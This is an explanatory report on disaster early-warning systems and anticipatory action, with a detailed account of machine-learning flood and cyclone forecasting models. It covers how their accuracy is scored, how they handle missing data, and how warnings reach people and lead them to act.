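# Machine-learning early-warning systems for disasters and climate impacts: accuracy, missing data and the human response

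## Forecasts, warnings and aid: the basic terms and the people involved

An early-warning system for disasters includes everything used to warn people of a coming flood, storm, drought or food shortage and help them prepare. Governments have long run such systems with rain gauges, river gauges and physical models of air and water. Over the past decade, forecasters have also begun to use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records instead of solving physical equations, mainly for rivers and weather. During the same period, aid agencies began to send money and supplies when a disaster was forecast instead of waiting for it to happen. Both changes were made in the hope that better forecasts would leave the people in a disaster's path better off.

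### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* uses UN definitions that separate a dangerous event from the harm it does. A hazard is a natural process or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property or disrupt economic life. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines exposure as the people, housing and other assets in places prone to hazards. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) suggests measuring it by counts, such as the number of people in an area. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines its title term as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or assets easier to harm.

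A river flood in an empty valley is a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. Two families living on the same riverbank face the same hazard and have the same exposure, but a family with brick walls, an upper floor and some savings is less vulnerable than one with mud walls and all its wealth in goats.

Multiplying the three together gives the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 houses stand on a flood plain, a flood with a 10% chance in any year reaches all of them, and such a flood destroys 30% of the houses it reaches. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.10, or 30 houses a year. Moving families away lowers the 1,000, and stronger walls lower the 30%. A forecast by itself changes none of the three. It only gives people a few hours or days to act, which may be too short to protect a house but is long enough to move the people, animals and documents inside it.

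Most forecasts describe only the hazard, such as the water depth or wind speed. An impact-based forecast also estimates what the water or wind will do to people and property, so it needs data on exposure and vulnerability as well.

### The four parts of an early-warning system

The official UN definition, in UNDRR's *early warning system*, joins monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness into one system, whose purpose is to let people and institutions act in time. WMO, the World Meteorological Organization, divides the system into four elements and calls them equally important:

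1. knowledge of the risk;
2. detection, monitoring, analysis and forecasting of the hazard;
3. communication of the warning;
4. the capability to prepare and respond.

A very small system can have all four. *Analysis-Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, Reuters, 2026) describes one in a poor suburb of Lima where floods and mudslides struck in 2017. Raquel Izarra, one of more than 60 volunteers, climbs to the roof twice a day in the rainy season, reads a homemade rain gauge and sends the figure to the authorities by WhatsApp. The volunteers start warning their neighbours after three to five days of steady rain, when they know the ravine above them is likely to give way. Izarra says that some volunteers stop monitoring because they have to earn a living, and that even the monthly phone bill can be hard to pay.

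Machine learning mostly improves the second element. It can help with the others, for example by mapping houses from satellite images, but forecasting models don't cover costs such as Izarra's phone bill.

### Anticipatory action and its neighbours

Anticipatory action is aid that an agency plans and funds in advance and releases in response to a forecast, before a hazard strikes or before its worst effects. *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, from Columbia University's National Center for Disaster Preparedness (NCDP), takes its definition from the UN's humanitarian office and lists three components, all agreed beforehand: a trigger, a set of activities and the finance. The trigger is the rule that sets which forecast releases which money. For example, if the forecast probability of a flood above a certain level passes 50%, the agency releases the money without a further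 decision.

Several other kinds of help look similar, and programmes often mix them. They differ in which event releases the money and when help arrives.

| Kind of help | What releases the money | When it usually reaches people |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness (shelters, drills, stocks) | An ordinary budget, with no particular forecast in view | Long before any one event |
| Anticipatory action | A forecast that crosses the agreed trigger | Before the hazard, or before its worst effects |
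| Insurance | A loss, or a measurement such as low rainfall | After the event or the failed season |
| Ordinary relief | An assessment of needs, often followed by an appeal to donors | After the event |

Insurance and anticipatory action are both pre-arranged finance, which is money committed before a disaster with rules for its release. An insured farmer or government usually pays a premium and holds a contract, whereas a family that receives anticipatory cash has normally paid nothing and often did not know the scheme existed. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) describes anticipatory action as a bridge between long-term risk reduction and disaster response.

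Anticipatory aid is hardest to distinguish from emergency response in slow disasters such as drought, which have no clear starting point. Agencies generally count cash as anticipatory if it arrives before families have to sell their animals and go hungry, even if the rains have already failed.

### Lead time and return period

Lead time is the time between a forecast and the event it forecasts, and it varies widely with the hazard. Paola Moschella, a glacier researcher in Peru, told Jessop and colleagues that authorities there have 15 to 20 minutes to respond once a debris flow begins. Google publishes river forecasts up to seven days ahead. Forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world, are made months ahead. A nowcast, an estimate of present conditions, has a lead time of zero.

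The lead time of a forecast is longer than the time people have to act on it. If officials take a day to approve a warning and another day to pass it to the villages, a three-day forecast leaves villagers one day to act.

The return period describes how rare an event is. A 10-year flood is one of a size that a river reaches or exceeds once in ten years on average, which gives it about a 10% chance in any single year. The phrase misleads people into expecting a timetable. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of escaping such a flood for ten years running is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance of at least one is therefore

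1 − (1 − 1/10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

By the same formula, a 100-year flood has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The calculation also assumes that the odds stay constant, and a warming climate weakens that assumption.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. Thirty years of records for one river contain about three 10-year floods, far too few to tell a good forecasting system from a lucky one.

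### Hits, misses and false alarms

Researchers score a warning system by comparing its alerts with what happened. A hit is an alert followed by an event, a miss is an event without an alert, and a false alarm is an alert without an event. If a river floods 10 times and a system issues 20 alerts, 6 of them each before a different flood, the system has 6 hits, 4 misses and 14 false alarms.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
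|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 6 hits | 14 false alarms | 20 |
| **No alert** | 4 misses | all the quiet days | |
| **Total** | 10 | | |

Precision is the share of alerts that were followed by a flood, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Recall, or the probability of detection, is the share of floods that were preceded by an alert, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm ratio is one minus precision, or 70%, so most alerts on this river are false alarms even though most floods are preceded by an alert.

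The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.4.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't get a high F1 score by doing well on only one of them. If the period lasted 1,000 days, a system that raised an alert every day would have perfect recall but a precision of 1%. The ordinary average would be about 50%, but the F1 score would be about 2%.

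The share of days a system gets right is a poor measure of its performance when events are rare. The system in the table was wrong on 18 of the 1,000 days, so it was right 98.2% of the time. A system that never issued an alert would have been right 99% of the time but useless. For this reason, precision, recall and F1 leave out the days with neither an event nor an alert.

F1 also has a weakness, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and they seldom are. Most forecasts come as probabilities, and someone must choose how high the probability has to be before an alert goes out. Suppose the operators raise this threshold, and the system now issues 8 alerts with 4 hits. Precision rises to 50%, recall falls to 40%, and F1 improves slightly, to 0.44, even though the system misses two more floods. The cost of a false alarm ranges from almost nothing for a needless text message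 to a great deal for a needless evacuation. The cost-loss rule accounts for this directly by weighing the cost of acting against the loss that acting prevents.

### Who does what

National weather and water services issue the official forecasts and warnings for their countries. Outside groups need these services even when their own models are better. Isaac Obai of the World Food Programme (WFP), quoted by NCDP, says nobody can put an AI forecast into operation without them. WMO, the UN agency for weather, climate and water, sets common standards for the services and publishes global outlooks. Its outlook *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) describes UN agencies using advance forecasts to prepare for the present El Niño. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs a global weather model whose output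 many other forecasters use as a starting point.

The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) coordinates aid agencies and manages the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which can pay out on a forecast as well as after a disaster. WFP delivers food and cash. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) tries to protect crops and herds, for instance by providing seed or animal feed before a drought. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement has national societies whose local volunteers can go door to door. GiveDirectly, an American charity, sends cash straight to poor households, in some programmes before a forecast flood. Google uses machine learning to produce river forecasts, which it publishes on its Flood Hub platform. Some governments let Google send alerts directly to the public, while others use its forecasts in their own and keep control of the alerts.

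In one East African project, WFP, Oxford University, ECMWF, a regional climate centre and the weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia use machine learning to turn ECMWF's global forecast into detailed local rainfall forecasts. Google's charitable arm pays for the work. The local forecasts are meant to guide anticipatory action, and NCDP expects them to last only if the national governments take them over.

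### From cyclone warnings to a global target

Bangladesh is often cited as a success for early warning. After a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, the country built up the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, a corps of volunteers who spread storm warnings. Another cyclone still killed 138,000 people in 1991. The government then improved its forecasts and the way it shared them, and built more shelters. When Cyclone Fani struck in 2019, fewer than 20 people in Bangladesh died, according to techyes' 2022 news article *United nations early warning systems extreme weather climate disasters*. Comparing these death tolls somewhat overstates the effect of the warnings, because Fani came ashore in India and had weakened by the time it reached Bangladesh, and because the shelters also helped.

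Elsewhere, warnings often led to no action. Jaime and colleagues blame gaps in communication, local capacity, finance and political will, and say anticipatory action arose in response to those failures. The 2011 famine in Somalia, which followed months of warnings, became a standard example. In 2015 Erin Coughlan de Perez and colleagues set out a remedy called forecast-based financing. Planners choose the forecast probability at which each action is worth taking, set the money aside, and write down in advance who must do what once a forecast reaches that probability. The Red Cross and Red Crescent tried the method in Togo and Uganda.

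The idea spread and became commonly known as "anticipatory action". *Getting Ahead of Humanitarian Crises* (2026), an evaluation by the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) for the German Foreign Office, describes how this niche concept became widely recognized within a decade. Agencies had 262 such schemes in 75 countries in 2025, 70% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *UN Report Links More Comprehensive Warning Systems to Lower Disaster Mortality* (2026). That year, 146 activations reached 9.6 million people in 54 countries, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). The money involved was little compared with spending on ordinary relief.

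On 23 March 2022 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced that early-warning systems should protect everyone in the world within five years. WMO (2023) quotes his estimate that a third of the world's people had no coverage at the time, and gives the target date as the end of 2027. The initiative, Early Warnings for All, has a lead organisation for each of the four elements. UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All* lists UNDRR as the lead on knowledge of risk, WMO on forecasting, the International Telecommunication Union on communication, and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation on preparedness.

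UNDRR and WMO track progress in WMO's yearly report, *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*. A multi-hazard system handles several kinds of danger. In the 2025 edition, 119 countries (60%) reported having one, according to WMO's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025). In the November 2026 edition, the number rose to 136 (70%).

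Those totals count countries that report having a system, not people who would receive a warning. Jessop and colleagues found in a draft of the 2026 report that only 64 countries, fewer than half of the 136, had capability in all four elements. The head of UNDRR has conceded that the world is unlikely to meet the 2027 target.

### Four separate questions

A disaster warning raises four separate questions: was the forecast right, did the warning arrive, did anyone act on it, and did acting reduce the harm? In real disasters, the answer can be yes to one and no to another, although news reports and project brochures often treat a yes to one as a yes to all.

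In August 2026 a glacier collapse in Nepal sent rock, ice and water down a valley and left thousands of people dead, injured or missing. The valley's flood-warning system was designed for the monsoon, and the torrent swept many people away before they could send the data that would have set off an alert. Both the forecast and the official warning failed. But people higher up the valley telephoned those below, and such calls led a headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, to evacuate 900 pupils, who survived. Dawadi told Jessop and colleagues that waiting for the official alert would have killed them all.

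More often, the failure comes after the forecast, when warnings don't reach people or people don't act on them. In the World Risk Poll, a survey by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, 80% of people who had been through a disaster in the previous five years had received at least one warning. The share was 95% in East Asia and 47% in Central and Western Africa. NewsNext's *One in five people still lack early warning systems* (2026) says a fifth of all people have no early-warning system, apparently by misreading the 80% figure, which covers only people who had been through a disaster. More usefully, it reports that 71% of people who got a warning in high-income countries acted on it, against 48% in low-income countries. If the African rate for warnings and the low-income rate for action both applied in one place, fewer than one in four people facing a disaster there would receive a warning and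 act on it, however good the forecast.

Harm is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In Rwanda's Karongi district, a tea farmer learned from local radio, text messages and a women's cooperative that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. The farmer reinforced the terraces, cleared the water channels and stored the dried leaves. How much this saved depends on what the rain would have done to unreinforced terraces. The same problem affects the UN's headline figure, that countries with fuller warning systems have disaster death rates 6.1 times lower than countries with weaker ones. Many of the countries with fuller systems are also richer, with sturdier houses, better roads and more hospitals, so the ratio does not show how much of the difference is due to warnings.

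## How machine-learning models forecast floods and storms

A river forecast begins with the rain that falls on a basin, or catchment, all the land that drains to one point on a river. If 60 mm of rain falls in a day on a basin of 1,000 square kilometres, the basin receives 60 million cubic metres of water. If the soil is already soaked and 40% of that water runs off within two days, the river gains an average of about 140 cubic metres per second. After a dry month, perhaps only 10% runs off, and the river gains about 35. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much water the basin already holds in its soil, snow and lakes, as well as how much rain is coming.

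### Two ways to turn rain into river flow

The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a service of the European Copernicus programme that runs on ECMWF's computers, tracks this water with physical equations. It uses a weather forecast to calculate how much water soaks into the ground, evaporates or runs off, then simulates the runoff's path downstream through a map of the world's rivers. The equations contain quantities that nobody can measure everywhere, such as how fast water drains through a particular soil. Engineers adjust these until the simulated flow matches river-gauge records. For a river without a gauge, they use the settings of a "donor" basin nearby or in a similar climate. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) note in *AIFL* that such models still have difficulty simulating complicated processes and need a great deal of computing to cover the globe.

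A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes the weather one day at a time and carries a set of numbers, called the cell state, from each day to the next. It has no equations for soil or snow. Training adjusts the network's weights until the flows it calculates come close to those gauges recorded.

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes the LSTM behind Google's Flood Hub. Its daily inputs include rainfall, temperature, sunshine, air pressure and snow, averaged over the river basin. It also uses 92 fixed attributes of each basin, such as slope, soil type, forest cover, reservoir volume and population. It predicts the average flow at the basin's outlet for each day of the coming week.

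Each number in the cell state changes by the same rule:

c_t = f_t × c_{t−1} + i_t × g_t

Here c_{t−1} is yesterday's value and c_t is today's. The forget gate, f_t, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of yesterday's value to keep. The candidate, g_t, lies between −1 and 1 and holds possible new content, and the input gate, i_t, sets how much of it to add. An output gate, o_t, then controls how much of the stored value goes on to the flow calculation:

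h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network recalculates every gate each day from that day's inputs, x_t, and the previous day's outputs, h_{t−1}. For the forget gate the formula is

f_t = σ(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1, and W, U and b are weights that training adjusts. The input and output gates have the same form, with weights of their own.

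Suppose one cell has come to represent stored snow and holds the value 2.0. On a snowy day, the forget gate is 1, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.4, so the value rises to 1 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2. The output gate stays near 0, so the cell adds almost nothing to the forecast flow. On the first warm day, the forget gate drops to 0.7 and nothing new comes in, so the value falls to 0.7 × 2.2 = 1.54. The output gate rises to 0.8, and the cell outputs 0.8 × tanh(1.54), or about 0.73, which raises the forecast flow.

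Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs learned the yearly build-up and melting of snow from records of precipitation and river flow, without anyone assigning a memory cell to snow. An ordinary LSTM's formulas also don't require the water entering and leaving a basin to balance, so it can forecast more water than fell there, although researchers have built variants that enforce this balance.

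### From a forecast flow to a flood map

Google's model gives a probability distribution for each day's flow instead of a single figure. It builds the distribution by adding together several simple curves:

p(q) = w₁L₁(q) + w₂L₂(q) + … + wₙLₙ(q)

In this formula q is the flow, the weights w add up to 1, and each L is an asymmetric Laplace curve, which has one peak and two tails that can fall away at different rates. This shape suits rivers, whose flow can rise far above its most likely value but can't fall far below it. During training, the network scores well when it gives a high probability to the flow that occurred.

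The distribution matters most when a storm may or may not hit the basin. If a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flow near 100 cubic metres per second and a 20% chance of one near 400, the mean is 160. That flow is unlikely, and anyone shown only the mean would not see the 20% chance of a flood. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested only the mean, however. In the journal's open review, the referee Wenzhong Li objected that this leaves the quality of the probabilities unexamined.

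A flow forecast doesn't show which streets will flood. In *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping*, Gauch outlines Google's next step, in which a second neural network estimates the chance that each small square of a map will be under water.

Averaging the weather over a whole basin discards information about where the rain fell. Rain from a cloudburst near the outlet can reach the gauge within hours, while rain from one in the headwaters may take days, yet both can produce the same basin average. Taccari and colleagues say this makes models that use basin averages poor at following water through lakes, dams and river branches. Google's researchers are working on models that split a basin into parts and pass the water between them. Daily averages cause a similar problem on small rivers, where a flood can rise and fall within a few hours. Google uses a separate model for urban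 flash floods.

### Forecasting a river that has no gauge

Taccari and colleagues cite advice from Frederik Kratzert and other hydrologists against training a separate model for each river. The hydrologists found that LSTMs usually do better when they train on many different rivers at once. Joint training also makes it possible to forecast ungauged basins, where no instrument measures the flow.

The LSTM uses the same weights for every river in its training set. Heavy rain runs quickly off steep clay and slowly off a sandy plain, so the network can fit both only if its gates depend on slope and soil as well as weather. Once it has learned that dependence, forecasters can apply it to a river outside the training set by entering that river's slope, soil and weather. The donor method in GloFAS also relies on similarities between basins, but it copies settings from particular rivers, whereas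 the LSTM learns from all the training rivers together.

In *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019), adding fixed attributes such as slope and soil raised one measure of an LSTM's skill from 0.39 to 0.69. The researchers also replaced the attributes with a code for each river that the network worked out from the river's own flow record. The code did just as well, so most of the gain came from giving the network some way to tell rivers apart. But the network can't work out a code for an ungauged river, because it has no flow record. Its slope and soil are still available from global maps.

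Google relies on this method because the countries most vulnerable to floods tend to have few gauges (Cohen, 2024, *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*). It works less well than having local records. Google's current model is clearly less accurate on rivers outside its training set, and probably least accurate on rivers unlike any in it.

### Google's first global model and its successor

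Google trained its first global model, which Grey Nearing and colleagues evaluated in *Nature* in 2024, on data from 5,680 gauges. The model used two LSTMs in sequence. The first processed the past year's weather, and the second processed the predicted weather from the day of the forecast onward. Predicted weather has different errors from observed weather. A small network converted the first LSTM's cell state into a starting state for the second.

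This hand-over sometimes left the second LSTM with cell values outside its normal range, and the forecast flow drifted for the first few days while those values settled, regardless of rainfall. Loike, Nearing and Cohen (2026), in *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources*, call the resulting kinks "forecast hairs".

Version 2, which Google announced in late 2024 and evaluated in full in April 2026, stacks two LSTMs and runs both continuously through the past year and the coming week, with no hand-over. The upper LSTM combines the lower one's output with the forecast weather to calculate the flow.

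Version 2 also handles missing data better. Each forecast uses a year of daily weather, so one missing day could break an unprotected model for the next 365 days. To prevent this, Google uses a masked mean. A separate small network turns each weather product's data into a list of numbers of the same length, and the model averages the lists available that day, leaving out any product that is late, such as satellite rainfall.

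In *How to deal with missing input data*, Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues (2025) tested the masked mean on 531 American basins with three weather products, deleting up to 60% of the daily inputs at random. Accuracy fell as the gaps grew, but the model kept producing forecasts, and it did slightly better overall than one that filled the gaps with zeros. The researchers also tried a more complex network that could weight each product differently, but on most rivers the weights stayed close to one third each, making the result nearly a plain average.

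The training set nearly tripled in size. Hydrologists Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz, who commented in the open review, counted 15,923 gauges, while Google announced 15,980. Most of the added gauges came from Caravan, an open collection of river records, and are in Europe and the Americas.

The third change was to add GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, as a source of predicted rain and temperature. Cohen and colleagues ran version 2 with and without it. For forecasts seven days ahead on ungauged rivers, version 2 without GraphCast had the same median score as version 1, 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always forecasting the river's average flow. With GraphCast, the score was 0.48. Adding GraphCast's weather forecasts therefore improved the score on these rivers more than the new design and 10,000 extra gauges did together. The extra gauges may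 have helped little because many are in regions that already had plenty.

These comparisons are rough, since Google chose the ungauged test rivers differently for the two versions. On gauged rivers the new design and data helped, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Dai Yamazaki, another referee, also suspected that some test rivers had no gauge in version 1's training set but had one in version 2's, which would make the new design look better than it is. GraphCast makes the forecast flow vary less, which could flatten the peaks that matter most in a flood.

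Google has published the code for both versions. Nearing and Cohen report in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tried the model and got forecasts about as good as those of traditional models calibrated to local rivers. The institute also wrote software that connects the model to a forecasting platform that many national services already use. A service that adopts the code can train the model on its own gauge records without giving them to Google.

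### Training on past weather and forecasting with predicted weather

Google's river records go back to 1980, but its archive of ECMWF forecasts starts only around 2012 and its GraphCast archive around 2016. For earlier years it uses ERA5-Land, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. The reconstruction draws on measurements that no forecaster has in advance. Google assumes that the reanalysis is similar enough to the forecasts to replace them, and Li, Konold and Schulz all asked for evidence of this.

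Taccari and colleagues at ECMWF compared daily rainfall totals in the ERA5-Land reanalysis with those in ECMWF's one-day forecasts for 2,003 basins. In the median basin, the totals differed by 4.5% of an average wet day's rain. The difference exceeded 12% in a tenth of basins and reached 64% in the worst case. Many of the largest differences were in Africa and South America. These differences affect the river forecasts of an LSTM trained only on the reanalysis. If the rainfall forecasts are consistently too wet over one basin, the model will keep predicting too much water there.

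Taccari and colleagues trained their model, AIFL (Artificial Intelligence for Floods), in two stages to deal with this. They started with the 22,371 gauges in Caravan and removed duplicates and faulty records, which left 18,588. They first trained the LSTM on reanalysis data from 1980 to 2019 so that it learned how basins respond to weather. They then fine-tuned it by continuing the training in smaller steps on real ECMWF forecasts from 2016 to 2019, at the 2,010 basins with suitable records.

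| | Google version 1 | Google version 2 | AIFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gauges | 5,680 | 15,923 | 18,588, then 2,010 |
| Weather used for each forecast | 365 days | 365 days | 180 days |
| Days forecast | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Output for each day | Probability distribution | Probability distribution | One figure |
| Treatment of forecast weather | A separate LSTM | A second, stacked LSTM | Fine-tuning on past forecasts |

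Fine-tuning improved forecasts for some rivers but made others worse. Taccari and colleagues scored the forecasts for each river with a version of the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines errors in timing, volume and variability and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. Fine-tuning raised the mean score across the test rivers from 0.21 to 0.44, but the median fell slightly. Scores improved for only 45% of rivers and became clearly worse for 23%. The mean rose because fine-tuning greatly improved forecasts for rivers where the model had previously failed badly. On New Zealand's Hokitika River, for example, the weather forecasts were too wet, and the model persistently overestimated the flow until fine-tuning corrected it. Avoiding a few very bad forecasts may justify a small loss of accuracy elsewhere, depending on who lives beside the rivers whose forecasts got worse.

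The long first stage helped only slightly. The two-stage model reached a median of 0.663, compared with 0.645 for a model trained on forecasts alone. A model trained on a mix of reanalysis and forecasts in a single stage did worse than both, at 0.604.

Fine-tuning also can't remove the errors that grow as a weather forecast extends further ahead. Taccari and colleagues used one-day forecasts throughout the second stage and in their main tests. When they fed the model ten-day forecasts instead, the median score fell from 0.66 to 0.22, almost entirely because the timing of rises and falls got worse. ECMWF's article for general readers, *AIFL* (2026), presents the model as a possible complement to the physics-based systems.

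### How AI weather models work

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion and heat for each. An AI weather model trains on pairs of snapshots from a reanalysis, one showing the atmosphere at a given hour and the other showing it six hours later. The network calculates the second snapshot from the first, and training reduces the error over decades of such pairs. After training, the model makes a forecast by repeating one step:

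(weather in 6 hours) = F(weather now)

The model uses each result as the input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. Errors also carry over, so developers often add a round of training on several consecutive steps.

These models still depend on conventional physics-based models, which help produce both the reanalysis and the estimate of present weather from which each new forecast starts. *ECMWF AIFS ENS forecast*, an entry in a public data catalogue, lists both as training data for ECMWF's own AI system.

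The great advantage of machine-learning models is speed. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Forecasters can therefore run a large ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together show the range of what may happen. Google's cyclone model produced 50 scenarios at a time in 2025 and produces 1,000 in 2026. A larger ensemble is more likely to include rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1% chance of striking a certain city at full strength, there is about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of 50 independent scenarios will include that outcome. With 1,000 scenarios, it should appear about ten times.

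ECMWF has run its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as a regular service alongside its physics-based model since February 2025. It added an ensemble of 51 forecasts that July (ECMWF, 2025). For forecasts several days ahead, the AI system's errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of the physics-based model, according to a later ECMWF newsletter. Rain forecasts improved by about 10%, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. The second version went live on 12 May 2026 and, according to ECMWF (2026), brought the centre's first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover.

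### Where a cyclone will go and how strong it will be

Large air currents steer a tropical cyclone, so a fairly coarse global model can forecast its track. The storm's strength depends on processes in a small core, which forecasters have usually simulated with separate, much finer models. The first AI weather models forecast tracks well but strength poorly.

AIFS makes storms too weak partly because its grid points are roughly 28 km apart, too far apart to capture a storm's core. The usual training method also weakens storms, because it penalises the square of each error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring 60-knot winds to a town or to miss it and leave the air calm. A forecast of 30 knots has the smallest expected squared error, even though the wind will be either 60 knots or zero. Over a whole map, this averaging produces a smooth, weak storm. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies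 in tropical cyclone forecasts*, a model with an extra round of training on several steps in a row predicted tracks better but made winds far too weak. Another model, fine-tuned without the chained steps, kept most of the gain in track accuracy while predicting storm strength about as well as the physics-based model.

Google's WeatherNext Cyclones, which its developers described in *Nature* in August 2026, trained on both global weather data and a database of the positions and strengths of nearly 5,000 past storms, so it forecasts a storm's strength directly instead of deriving it from the coarse grid. In tests on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Three days ahead, its position error was around 100 km and its wind-speed error around 11 knots. Google DeepMind's researchers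 say they don't fully understand how it does so well on a 28 km grid.

An extra day of lead time is a large gain, and results from live use support that finding. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025. That year, the model helped the center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. By September 2026, the model's track forecasts for the season were more accurate than the center's own in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). Lowry got the figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Google's *Nature* paper also lists a James Franklin as an author.

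In October 2026, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while Google's AI model forecast from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, presents this as a win for AI. A single storm proves little, but this one fits the record of two seasons. But the success doesn't extend to AI models in general. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, warns that they differ widely in quality.

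ECMWF has tried a simpler way to forecast storm strength. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) left AIFS unchanged and trained a second system to predict its errors. They trained it on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on those from 2025. The correction reduced AIFS's average underestimate of wind speed from almost 29 knots to about 2. The typical error fell to around 11 knots, matching Google's model on the same storms.

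The correction helped most with rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day and people have little time to prepare. The error in those cases fell from about 70 knots to 23. All the systems in the comparison still underestimated the peak of some of these storms. As of August 2026, ECMWF had not yet put the correction into real-time use.

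## What counts as an accurate flood forecast

Google's first global river model missed 66% of 10-year floods under one definition of a correct forecast and 94% under another, for the same rivers and years. Hydrologists also score models on every day of the record, including days without floods, so a model can score very well while missing every flood.

### Scores that cover every day

The most common score for river models is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE. The scores given earlier for Google's two versions on ungauged rivers, such as 0.37 and 0.48, were medians of it. The formula is

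NSE = 1 − Σ(forecast − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean)²

where the sums run over all days and the mean is the river's average observed flow. The top of the fraction is the model's total squared error. The bottom is the error of someone who forecast the average flow every day. A model that only matches the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit.

On a river with marked wet and dry seasons, a model can get a high NSE just by predicting the seasons correctly, because they account for most of the variation in flow. Floods also affect the score, since squaring gives large errors extra weight and the largest errors often come during floods, but the effect can be small. Suppose a river runs at 20 cubic metres per second for 182 days, at 100 for 180 days and at 200 during a three-day flood, and overflows its banks at 150. A model that forecasts every ordinary day perfectly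 but predicts only 120 during the flood has an NSE of 0.97, even though it missed the only flood of the year.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, combines three comparisons between the forecast and the river: whether the two rise and fall together, whether they vary by the same amount, and whether they have the same average. A perfect forecast scores 1 on each. To calculate the KGE, hydrologists square each score's distance from 1, add the three squares, take the square root, and subtract the result from 1. They can also look at the three scores separately to tell a model with bad timing from one that always predicts too much water. A model can still miss flood peaks and get a high KGE. On the imaginary river above, the KGE is also about 0.97.

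Forecasting the average flow every day scores 0 on NSE but 1 − √2, or about −0.41, on KGE, because the forecast gets the average right but earns nothing for timing or variation. A KGE of 0.2 therefore can't be compared directly with an NSE of 0.2.

Real models show the same gap between everyday accuracy and flood detection. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) compared their model with four others on 1,033 rivers, mostly in North America, for the year to October 2021. Their model had a median NSE of 0.59, compared with 0.56 for version 1 of Google's model, 0.36 for RiverMamba and 0.16 for GloFAS. Their model also had the highest F1 score for detecting 1.5-year and 2-year floods. But RiverMamba scored highest for 5-year and 10-year floods, and GloFAS, which had the worst NSE, scored highest for 20-year floods.

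The models' ranking for large floods is uncertain because the year contained only 92 days of 20-year flooding across all the rivers, and because RiverMamba has the advantage of using GloFAS's river flow estimates as an input. Even so, the NSE ranking was a poor guide to which model would predict a large flood.

### How Google scored its first global model

Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* that version 1's forecasts for ungauged rivers, up to five days ahead, were about as reliable as GloFAS's nowcasts, or more reliable. They also claimed that version 1 was at least as accurate for 5-year floods as GloFAS was for 1-year floods.

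They based these claims on precision, recall and F1, which suit flood warnings better than the NSE does. Their test was also strict in one respect, because the model's training data included neither the river nor the years it was forecasting. GloFAS had an easier test, since engineers had calibrated it on some of the same rivers.

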